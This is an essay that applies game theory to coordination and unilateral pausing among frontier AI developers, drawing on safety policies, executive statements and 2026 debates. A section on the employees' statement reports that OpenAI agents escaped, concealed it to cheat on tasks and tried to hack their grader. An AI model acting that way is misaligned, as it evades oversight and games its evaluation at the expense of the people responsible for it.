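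The size of the acceleration is uncertain. According to Lorica, the estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble ordinary research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, so readers cannot check it.

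METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She estimates that AI must be making researchers about ten times as productive to double the overall pace, because progress also depends on computing power and new ideas become harder to find. This estimate is also a reason for caution, because AI's contribution would have to keep growing just to maintain the present speed.

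Faster progress at one company does not prove that it will gain a decisive lead. If AI doubles the speed of every leading developer, the gaps between them stay the same in months, but a three-month gap contains twice as much progress as before and could be more dangerous for whoever is behind. METR's findings are therefore better evidence that the time to respond is shrinking than that one developer will gain a permanent lead.

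Leads will probably remain temporary. The best open-weight model was only 93 days behind by Raschka's measure, and methods spread as employees change jobs and companies study each other's products. Anthropic said its redactions protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it expects its rivals to be able to use what it knows. Companies also deal with each other repeatedly over customers, chips and technical standards, as states do over trade and security. A betrayed party could respond in any of these areas, even if it had fallen behind in AI.

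This counter-argument is convincing for a breach such as releasing a model without an agreed test, because rivals would notice and could do the same with their next model. It is weaker if a developer secretly uses AI to automate its own research, since rivals might not find out until the lead was too large to overcome. Amodei proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over building better AI. If such limits held, they would also preserve the time players need to enforce any other agreement.

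### What companies promise if rivals do not follow

Several developers have written into their safety policies how they would respond to less careful rivals. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. The clause drew criticism (Fortune, 2025).

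Google DeepMind had made a broader reservation two months earlier. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. Google DeepMind could therefore hold back on its own safeguards even if no rival had released a dangerous system.

The exceptions in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy have widened over time. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It envisaged loosening this rule only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state, and in consultation with governments. A footnote in the October 2024 version said that Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection,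 but that it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

The February 2026 version removed the commitment to pause. An Anthropic executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, was the newest version Anthropic (2026) listed on December 2.

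In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it can replace Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI assistance has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and further acceleration seems likely.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
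- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make this argument, it will match or exceed their protection and delay until it does.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a close competitor has weak safeguards, although it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. If it judges that the industry's models pose a high risk and goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must explain that reasoning in a published risk report. If the reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

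These promises may soon apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced it had met the threshold for accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Later that month, it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

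### Reciprocity or unraveling

One can read these clauses as prudent reciprocity. A trigger strategy works only if betrayal has consequences, and a developer that promised restraint no matter what its rivals did would give them no reason to show restraint too. The right to stop also makes it less risky to trust rivals, which may make a developer more willing to cooperate. In the repeated game with δ at 0.75, a player who always restrains gets nothing in any round against one who always races, while a trigger player loses out only in the first round. To do as well as always racing, unconditional restraint requires a trust of 0.50, while the trigger strategy requires only 0.20.

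Anthropic makes a similar case for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes, believes the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake.

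On a less favorable reading, each clause gives rivals another reason to expect racing. Anthropic's own explanation partly supports this. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The company gave up its pledge because it expected others to race, which is how restraint fails in a stag hunt before anyone has defected. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, argues that the old policy had read as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. The exceptions of 2023 and 2024 make the change less abrupt, but they covered much narrower cases.

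Anthropic had an exception for careless rivals before Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote theirs, but this order does not show that one company influenced another. All three might have reacted to the same commercial pressure. To show that expectations had unraveled, one would need evidence that a company relaxed its safeguards because another had reserved the right to do so.

The policies also differ in where they start. OpenAI's clause resembles a trigger strategy, since the company keeps its safeguards until a rival releases something dangerous. Anthropic promises to match careful competitors only when it has strong evidence about all of them. If two equally advanced developers both followed this rule, neither would have to delay until it had such evidence about the other, though either could choose to. Each might wait indefinitely for that evidence. The standard is also much higher than the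 20 percent confidence that a trigger player needs in the example, or even the two thirds needed in the one-round game.

False alarms are a danger for any policy that responds to rivals. If two developers use trigger strategies, and each has a 5 percent chance per round of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, the chance that restraint lasts ten rounds is only 36 percent. If four developers each watch the other three, with the same error rate for each rival, the chance of a single round without a false alarm is 54 percent. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) found that people who played repeated dilemmas with such errors often waited for a second or third betrayal before retaliating, and often returned to cooperation afterwards.

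OpenAI's conditions could serve a similar purpose. Confirming a change before responding makes a false alarm less likely, and a public announcement gives the rival a chance to correct any error. Because OpenAI would stay more protective than its rival, a rival with the same clause could not use OpenAI's response as grounds for lowering its own safeguards further. These benefits depend on an accurate comparison of the two companies' safeguards, but OpenAI would make that comparison itself and has a commercial interest in the result.

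## Promises and public statements

A developer that wants its rivals to expect restraint can tell them that it will hold back. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk if sending them doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and they bind nobody. Players in a stag hunt agree about which equilibrium is better, but Robert Aumann (1990) argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* that a single honest statement from each player would not be enough for them to reach it.

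### Why a promise may prove nothing

Suppose developer A promises developer B that it will restrain. With the running payoffs, A would make the same promise if it planned to race, because racing gets it 3 if B restrains and only 2 if B races. A wants B to restrain whatever A itself intends to do, so B learns nothing from the promise. This is true even if A likes mutual restraint best. A may trust B too little to risk restraining, and still hope that the promise will raise its payoff from 2 to 3.

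The objection depends on T being larger than P. In the older version of the game, where the two are equal, a hare hunter gains nothing by luring someone else to the stag, so he has no reason to lie and his promise to hunt stag is believable. For AI developers, T is probably larger, because one that races alone gets more of the market and avoids the danger of a second reckless project. In the earlier illustration with a joint risk of 20 percent, a developer that puts C at 4 gets 0.25 from racing alone and −0.4 from racing against a rival, so it gains 0.65 if it persuades the rival to hold back.

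The economist Joseph Farrell is more optimistic about talk. He argues that a promise in a stag hunt is worth keeping once the other side believes it. If B believes A's promise, B restrains, and A gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. In a prisoner's dilemma with T at 5, A would do better to break it. According to Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Farrell and his co-author Matthew Rabin accept Aumann's logic but suspect that talk will bring about the better outcome anyway. Part of the disagreement is about when A decides. Aumann assumes that A has already decided to race when it speaks, while Farrell assumes that A speaks first, expects B to believe it, and then finds that restraint is the better choice.

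A weak promise can change B's choice if B is already nearly willing to restrain. Suppose B is 60 percent confident that A will restrain, and that an A that intends to restrain always promises to. If every would-be racer makes the same promise, B stays at 60 percent and races. If only three quarters of would-be racers make it, hearing the promise raises B's confidence to two thirds, the minimum B needs to restrain. But if B starts at 30 percent, the promise works only if almost four in five would-be racers refuse to make it.

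### Messages in the laboratory

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) tested messages in a stag hunt. A player who hunted hare always earned 800 points. Two players who both hunted stag earned 1,000 each, and a player who hunted stag alone earned nothing. Hunting stag therefore had the higher expected score only if the other player was more than 80 percent likely to hunt stag too. Players met in groups of eleven and changed partners every round. In some sessions, one player in each pair could announce a move before both chose. In others, both announced moves at the same time. The announcements were not binding. The table shows how often both players hunted stag in the last eleven rounds.

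| Messages | Both hunted stag |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| From one player | 53% |
| From both players | 91% |

One-way messages probably did worse because only the receiver learns what the other player plans. The sender still has to guess whether the receiver believed the message. When both players announce stag, each has some evidence about the other.

These payoffs set T equal to P, so they leave out the temptation that worried Aumann. Charness included it by testing one-way messages in a game where even a hare hunter wants the other player to hunt stag. Players chose stag 35 percent of the time without messages and 94 percent of the time after a message announcing stag. When senders instead chose their move before their message, behavior was no longer statistically distinguishable from play without messages. People seem to trust a message only when the sender has yet to choose a move,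 since a sender who has already chosen may be covering for that choice.

Economists at the University of Manchester compared the two kinds of payoffs directly and found more support for Aumann. Messages again moved players toward the better equilibrium, but less so when a hare hunter stood to gain from the other player's stag hunting. This temptation therefore seems to weaken promises, but less than Aumann thought, since he expected it to make them useless.

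Talk can also help larger groups coordinate. In *The Effects of Costless Pre-play Communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) let groups of nine exchange messages before games in which pay depended on the group's lowest or median choice. These groups coordinated much better than groups that could not communicate. This is encouraging for an industry with several leading developers, because coordination in large groups without messages nearly always collapsed in such games.

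People outside a laboratory can compare promises with past conduct. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, gave some players a message from their partner and showed others what the partner had done in the previous round. Both kinds of information improved cooperation, and which worked better depended on the game. A follow-up experiment gave players more than one signal about the same partner. Outcomes improved when the signals agreed and worsened when they conflicted.

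AI companies differ from these experimental subjects, who announce one of two moves in a game that starts within seconds. A company has usually ordered its chips and planned its next training run before its chief executive calls for restraint, which is closer to the sessions where Charness found that messages had no effect. The company can still change those plans, but its rivals cannot easily tell whether it has.

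### The employees' statement and the accident

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026, with 1,134 signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). An early version of the statement lists 1,171 signatories, and a later version lists 1,386 (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories include people with a say in company strategy, such as Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that every company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together.

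John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, used the language of game theory to explain why he signed. He said the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A public list of names does this well because a researcher at OpenAI who privately worries about the pace can see that hundreds of people at rival companies share the worry, and knows that they can see it too.

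However, the statement made it common knowledge only that many people see a need for mechanisms. A developer in a stag hunt needs to know that its rivals will show restraint if it does, and nobody promised that. The signatories only made a request to the US government, and in their personal comments they did not speak for their employers. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, wrote that such measures work only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse. Schulman seems to have noticed the lack of commitments between companies, since he also wanted them to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

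By September, the escape of OpenAI's agents had also given the companies a common warning. The agents' targets included Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents organized the escape themselves to cheat on their tasks, and concealed what they were doing. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they also tried to hack the program that graded them. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation.

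Every developer could read the same investigation and knew that the others could too, so the accident could help developers coordinate more than a worrying test result that only one company knows about.

But a rival that blames OpenAI's carelessness may only become more convinced that it should win the race itself. Amodei argues against this reading, pointing out that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wants every frontier company to act as if the accident had been its own. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

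### What the executives endorsed

Amodei published the essay on Saturday, September 12, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused industry leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). He calls for pacing AI development in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second requires the rest of the industry to take part, and parts of it raise legal problems that governments would need to help resolve.

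Three rivals answered within nine hours. The table draws on the timeline from Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, and Altman's full post from Reece (2026), *Pacing the frontier*.

| Time (Eastern) | Speaker | What he endorsed | What he committed his company to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slower progress, in three steps | Access for outside evaluators |
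| About 11:00 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | The need to "pace the frontier" | Access for outside evaluators, details to follow |
| 7:00 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay's direction, with details still to work out | Nothing |

No one named a speed, a date or a model that his company would delay. The two commitments were public promises about access rather than pace, and no court could enforce them. Evaluators inside a company could eventually show rivals whether it was keeping to a limit, but no limit existed in September.

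Altman went slightly further in the following days. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That removed one excuse for delay, though "addressing safety" need not mean slowing down.

### What the companies did next

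OpenAI's clearest slowdown was its pause in frontier training after a model escaped. The pause came before Amodei's essay, so it could not have been a response to it. On August 18, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources to safety.

In the second half of September, OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna, then GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) describes them as mid-tier and cheaper models whose main selling points were price and safety features. Opus 5.5 roughly matched the more expensive Fable 5.1 on most work. These launches broke no promise, because pacing concerns the most capable models and a cheaper model need not push the frontier. They still gave rivals and customers the impression of a race, and a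 developer looking for signs of restraint would have found none in them. The newsletter also reports that OpenAI disclosed nine incidents in which its models had misbehaved, which added to the evidence of danger that it shares with its rivals.

Amodei disclosed more substantial steps in November. He wrote that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also said the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure it against theft and improve its alignment. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is real restraint if his account is accurate, but rivals learned of it from Anthropic itself, and Amodei did not make it conditional on anything they did.

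On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. A rival could read this as support for a distant limit, or as notice that OpenAI would continue at full speed until it reached that limit.

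### Willingness, cheap talk or self-interest

On the most hopeful interpretation, the companies learned something new about one another from September's exchange. Public endorsements could ease the doubt that leads two developers to race even when both are willing to slow down. Rivals probably learned the most from Musk's endorsement, because he had conspicuously stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. The four men also answered one another in public, so each knew that the others had seen his reply. This resembled the two-way messages that worked so well in Cooper and colleagues' experiments.

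The endorsements left out the most important information, which is whether each company would hold back once the others did, even if it could then take the lead. An executive would have to commit to this credibly to reveal a stag hunt, because players in a prisoner's dilemma can also sincerely call for mutual restraint. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", where neither will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if that assurance would be enough to make them slow down, they are in a stag hunt.

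Cheap talk explains the endorsements at least as well. A company that intended to race would also have endorsed the plan, since it would gain if its rivals slowed down and lose nothing by agreeing with one that contained no numbers. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* suggests that nobody seems willing to slow the race.

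The statements had some downside for the companies that made them. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the days after the essay, and Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some startups that buy from the two companies became nervous. But investors and customers reacted before anyone could tell which companies would follow through. A bluffing company faced the same downside as a sincere one, so the downside did little to distinguish them.

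The companies also had commercial reasons to speak. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that a public turn to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff about a possible joint pause when OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. He later said that the shift toward safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

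Self-interest does not fully explain the companies' public statements. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which postponed a very large sum of money. Sacks suspected a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, but *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company seeking only protection from regulation would be unlikely to ask for either. Mowshowitz still criticizes Anthropic's strategy of leading by example, because it also gives rivals a reason to race.

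Restraint is just as useful to rivals when the motive is selfish. If a company holds back because it fears a harsher law or a collapse of public trust, its payoff from racing alone has fallen, and it may prefer restraint for as long as that pressure lasts. But rivals then have to predict the pressure as well as the company's behavior. An executive who called for pacing because of an election might lose interest after it.

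The evidence suggests that the statements of 2026 made it much harder for any of these companies to believe that it was alone in its worry, but gave them little reason to expect restraint. Suppose four developers must all hold back, decide independently, and face the payoffs in the running example. Each must then be about 87 percent confident in each of the others. If a developer starts out 60 percent confident in another, the other's endorsement raises that confidence enough only if no more than about 22 percent of would-be racers would have given the same endorsement. An endorsement as vague as those of September 12 is very unlikely to meet that test. A promise to delay a named model for a stated period, provided that named rivals did the same, would have been harder for a would-be racer to make, because everyone could have seen the racer break it.

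## Moving first and conditional commitments

A developer whose promises do little to persuade its rivals can hold back first, to its own disadvantage, and hope that they follow. It can also promise to hold back only if they do, so that it never has to do so alone. Either method could get an industry's developers to stop racing each other. In November 2026, several well-known writers on AI argued over whether the most careful companies should stop first.

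### The price of a trial pause

Suppose two developers face the running payoffs, both race, and each gets 2 a round. One of them pauses for a single round to see whether the other will follow. It gets 0 in that round, so the trial costs it 2. If the rival follows, both get 4 from then on, a gain of 2 a round for N rounds. If the rival keeps racing, the developer goes back to racing too. With q as the chance that the rival follows, the trial pays if

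2Nq > 2, or q > 1/N

With five rounds to come, a 20 percent chance of success is enough to justify trying restraint, compared with two thirds in a single round. The threshold is lower because a failed trial brings a loss in only one round, while the gains from a successful one continue in every round that follows.

This assumes that the developer can return to the race where it left it. If a failed pause also loses it customers, staff or technical ground worth 1 in each later round, the condition becomes

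2Nq > 2 + N(1 − q), or q > (N + 2) / 3N

| Rounds to come | Chance needed if failure costs one round | Chance needed if failure also costs 1 a round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 47% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 5% | 37% |

When many rounds remain, a pause is worth trying even with a very small chance of success, provided that failure does no lasting damage. If failure does cause lasting damage, the required chance never falls below a third, because a longer future also means more rounds spent behind. A developer can reduce the potential loss by pausing for less time. A half-round pause loses 1 unit of payoff and needs only a 10 percent chance of success in the five-round case without lasting damage, but it gives the rival less time to notice and respond. These numbers are illustrative, as are the payoffs used to calculate them.

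### Which pauses a bluffer would copy

Whether the rival follows depends partly on what it learns from the pause. An act is a costly signal if a player intending to race would lose too much by imitating it. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd applies this idea to states that mistrust each other. He finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A trustworthy player has a stag hunter's preferences, while an untrustworthy one would rather exploit a cooperative partner.

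The trial pause shows how this can work. Suppose a bluffer plans to race as soon as its rival holds back. If the bluff works, it gets 5 from racing alone instead of 2 for one round, a gain of 3, before the rival starts racing again. A sincere developer gains 10 over five rounds if the rival follows. If the pause lowers a developer's payoff by 2, the sincere developer needs a 20 percent chance that the rival will follow to break even, and the bluffer needs 67 percent. If the pause lasts two rounds and lowers the payoff by 4, the sincere developer needs 40 percent, and the bluffer would lose even if it were certain to fool its rival.

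Kydd discusses the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev as a case of reassurance. In December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A government that planned to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks, while one that wanted only to defend itself could spare many of them. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the theory in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects.

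A patient bluffer, which restrains itself for four rounds and races only in the fifth, is harder to expose. It gains 11, slightly more than the sincere developer, so it would give up at least as much for a pause. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe a more serious version of this problem, asking how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government that did intend to use it that way would gain even more from calming its rivals than a peaceful one would, so it would make any sacrifice that a peaceful one would make.

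Patell and Guest therefore classify costs by when the sender incurs them. The examples in the table apply their four kinds of cost to an AI developer.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A delayed training run |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Yearly funding for outside evaluators |
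| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | A deposit that it forfeits by racing |

Sunk and installment costs can show how much a sender cares, but they don't reduce its temptation to race later, whereas a deposit does. In the prisoner's dilemma where racing alone brings 5, a deposit worth more than 1 lowers that payoff below the 4 from mutual restraint, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Patell and Guest warn that there may be no deposit large enough if the prize is lasting dominance, and that a sum that seems substantial today could be trivial after rapid AI-driven growth. They add that leaders and their aims change, so an honest signal can become outdated. Among companies that are only months apart, the gain from a single breach is usually smaller, so a deposit is more likely to outweigh it.

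Anthropic's delay of its next training run was mostly a sunk cost. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay ran from November to January and that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Rivals could reasonably see some good faith in this. But one purpose of the delay was better protection against theft, which is also useful to a company that intends to race. A commenter on the same post argues that Anthropic has made other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. A company that was bluffing would find those sacrifices harder to copy for long than the delay.

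### The argument over stopping alone

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, discussed many of these issues in March in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026). He distinguishes two ways a developer can hold back on its own. It can "burn a lead" by slowing down while it is ahead, which gains only as much time as the lead lasts. Or it can drop out and let others pass, but those who continue would still pose a danger. He therefore emphasizes restraint shared by several actors, and thinks even temporary success would help.

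Carlsmith also gives an example with two countries. One country sees a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its competitor does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. He points out that the country may want to hold back if the other does, as in a stag hunt, but this depends on how bad it thinks a world led by its competitor would be. Suppose it values extinction at 0, a world under its own leadership at 1, and a world in which neither rushed at the average of its own leadership and the competitor's. It then prefers mutual restraint to racing alone if it values a world led by its competitor at more than about 0.11. A government that considers such a world hardly better than extinction is in a prisoner's dilemma, even though rushing multiplies the risk of extinction by five. Carlsmith also warns that a country which assumes its competitor will defect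 can cause it to do so.

The argument in November began with *Against SURA*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, which includes the view that a company worried about AI must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it, that its worried employees should quit, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do.

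Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves. Alexander's earlier *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause and an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead during a unilateral one. The dispute is about what careful developers should do while no mutual pause exists.

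Alexander wants the leading companies to keep their lead. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker explains why in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He argues that precautions such as closer monitoring and delays are expensive, and that a company can take them only if it is ahead. In his view, if the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

This argument works only if the lead is long enough to be useful. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead time that it could use for caution. If that is right, the company would spend years racing to gain a few weeks of caution at the end. Alexander's second choice would help more, since several careful companies that paused together would have to stay ahead of only the less careful ones. But they would still need a way to trust one another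 at the most dangerous moment, when each might be close to winning.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that every developer can justify itself in the same way. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he summarizes the fallback as a plan for careful companies to race to widen their lead, pause together when AI is about to become truly dangerous, make one system as safe as possible, and release it just before others catch up. He considers this functionally the same as the nationalist case for building powerful AI before the enemy does. The objection is strong in a stag hunt because a rival cannot see that a developer is racing for good reasons and has to respond to the racing.

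In a reply that Pace quotes, Alexander says he would not ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs, or ask Ukrainians to desert their army because war is evil. Pace instead imagines drug cartels planning to overthrow a government, and a group of citizens raising an army to overthrow it before the cartels do. They disagree about how much danger the careful company adds. Alexander's comparisons fit if the company's AI would be much safer than its rivals'. Pace's fits better if the difference is small, as in Carlsmith's example, where winning the race lowers the risk of extinction only from 60 to 50 percent.

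The writers also disagree about timing. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years, partly because AI could not survive without robots to maintain the infrastructure it needs. He thinks a pause now would later look as silly as OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2, an early language model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the group that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Decker has a point if a lead can be used only once. But METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed makes it look risky to count on three years. A worried developer also needs time to persuade others before the danger arrives.

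Mowshowitz thinks that people who quit AI companies and sound the alarm obviously do some good. According to him, Alexander believes that stopping alone would make even a mutual pause less likely. Decker thinks that activists lose influence over companies when they treat anyone who works at one as indecent. The events of September give Mowshowitz some support. An Anthropic researcher resigned in protest days before Amodei called for pacing, although OpenAI's accident had already made the subject urgent. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that few people trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it. A company would probably do more to overcome this distrust by giving up revenue than by publishing another essay.

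Decker's last objection is that a pause would never end, because nobody can prove that an AI is not secretly scheming. Carlsmith's version of restraint does not require such proof. He compares it to a responsible scaling policy, with standards that developers must meet at each new level of capability, and he would weigh the benefits of each additional delay against its downsides. People could still argue about when to resume, but a pause could end once developers met the standards.

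Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one leading company stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research as well. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, move people to safety work and products, and resume training if nobody followed. This is close to the trial pause in the example. Its value depends on how easily the company could resume competing, and keeping its staff and selling its existing models should help. A company with a one-month lead would still fall behind during a six-week pause, so the 47 percent figure may describe its position better than the 20 percent one.

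The writers' positions are closest on this question. Mowshowitz calls the practical differences smaller than they first appear and expects moderate forms of unilateral stopping to help even if no global pause follows. Alexander's definition covers only stopping with no plan for what happens if the race continues, so it excludes Irving's proposal, which includes such a plan. The remaining question is how likely others are to follow, and nobody in the debate has good evidence on that.

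Countries face the same choice. Lifland's group would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume as slowly as it safely could if negotiations failed. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei, by contrast, supports a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. In the essay announcing Anthropic's delay, Amodei wrote that American models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A three-month pause would use up a quarter to a half of a lead that size.

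### Promises that depend on others

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back that takes effect, or stays in effect, only if named others hold back too. In an assurance contract, each member of a group makes a pledge that binds only if enough others make it. Some crowdfunding sites work this way, and backers pay nothing unless the project reaches its target.

Suppose two developers can sign a contract that obliges both to restrain if both sign, and leaves both free to race if either refuses. A developer that signs gets 4 if its rival also signs and 2 otherwise, while one that refuses gets 2 either way. Signing never leaves a developer worse off, so it can sign without trusting its rival. This holds even if racing against a restrained rival would bring 5, because refusing to sign leaves the rival free to race too. With that payoff, however, each developer would gain by breaking the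 contract after both had signed, so someone has to enforce it.

Conditional commitments remove the risk of restraining alone, but developers may still not sign them. Refusing is also safe, and if signing is even slightly burdensome, each developer may wait to see what the other does. In 1998, the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy he called a dominant assurance contract. If too few people sign, the organizer pays a bonus to those who did, so signing is better than refusing whatever the others do. A government could offer AI companies a similar bonus, perhaps in computing power.

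If two developers each promise to pause only after the other does, both can wait forever. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has the same problem. A contract avoids this deadlock by setting a date on which both must stop. A vague trigger, such as a rival's lack of "comparable" safeguards, makes disputes about compliance more likely.

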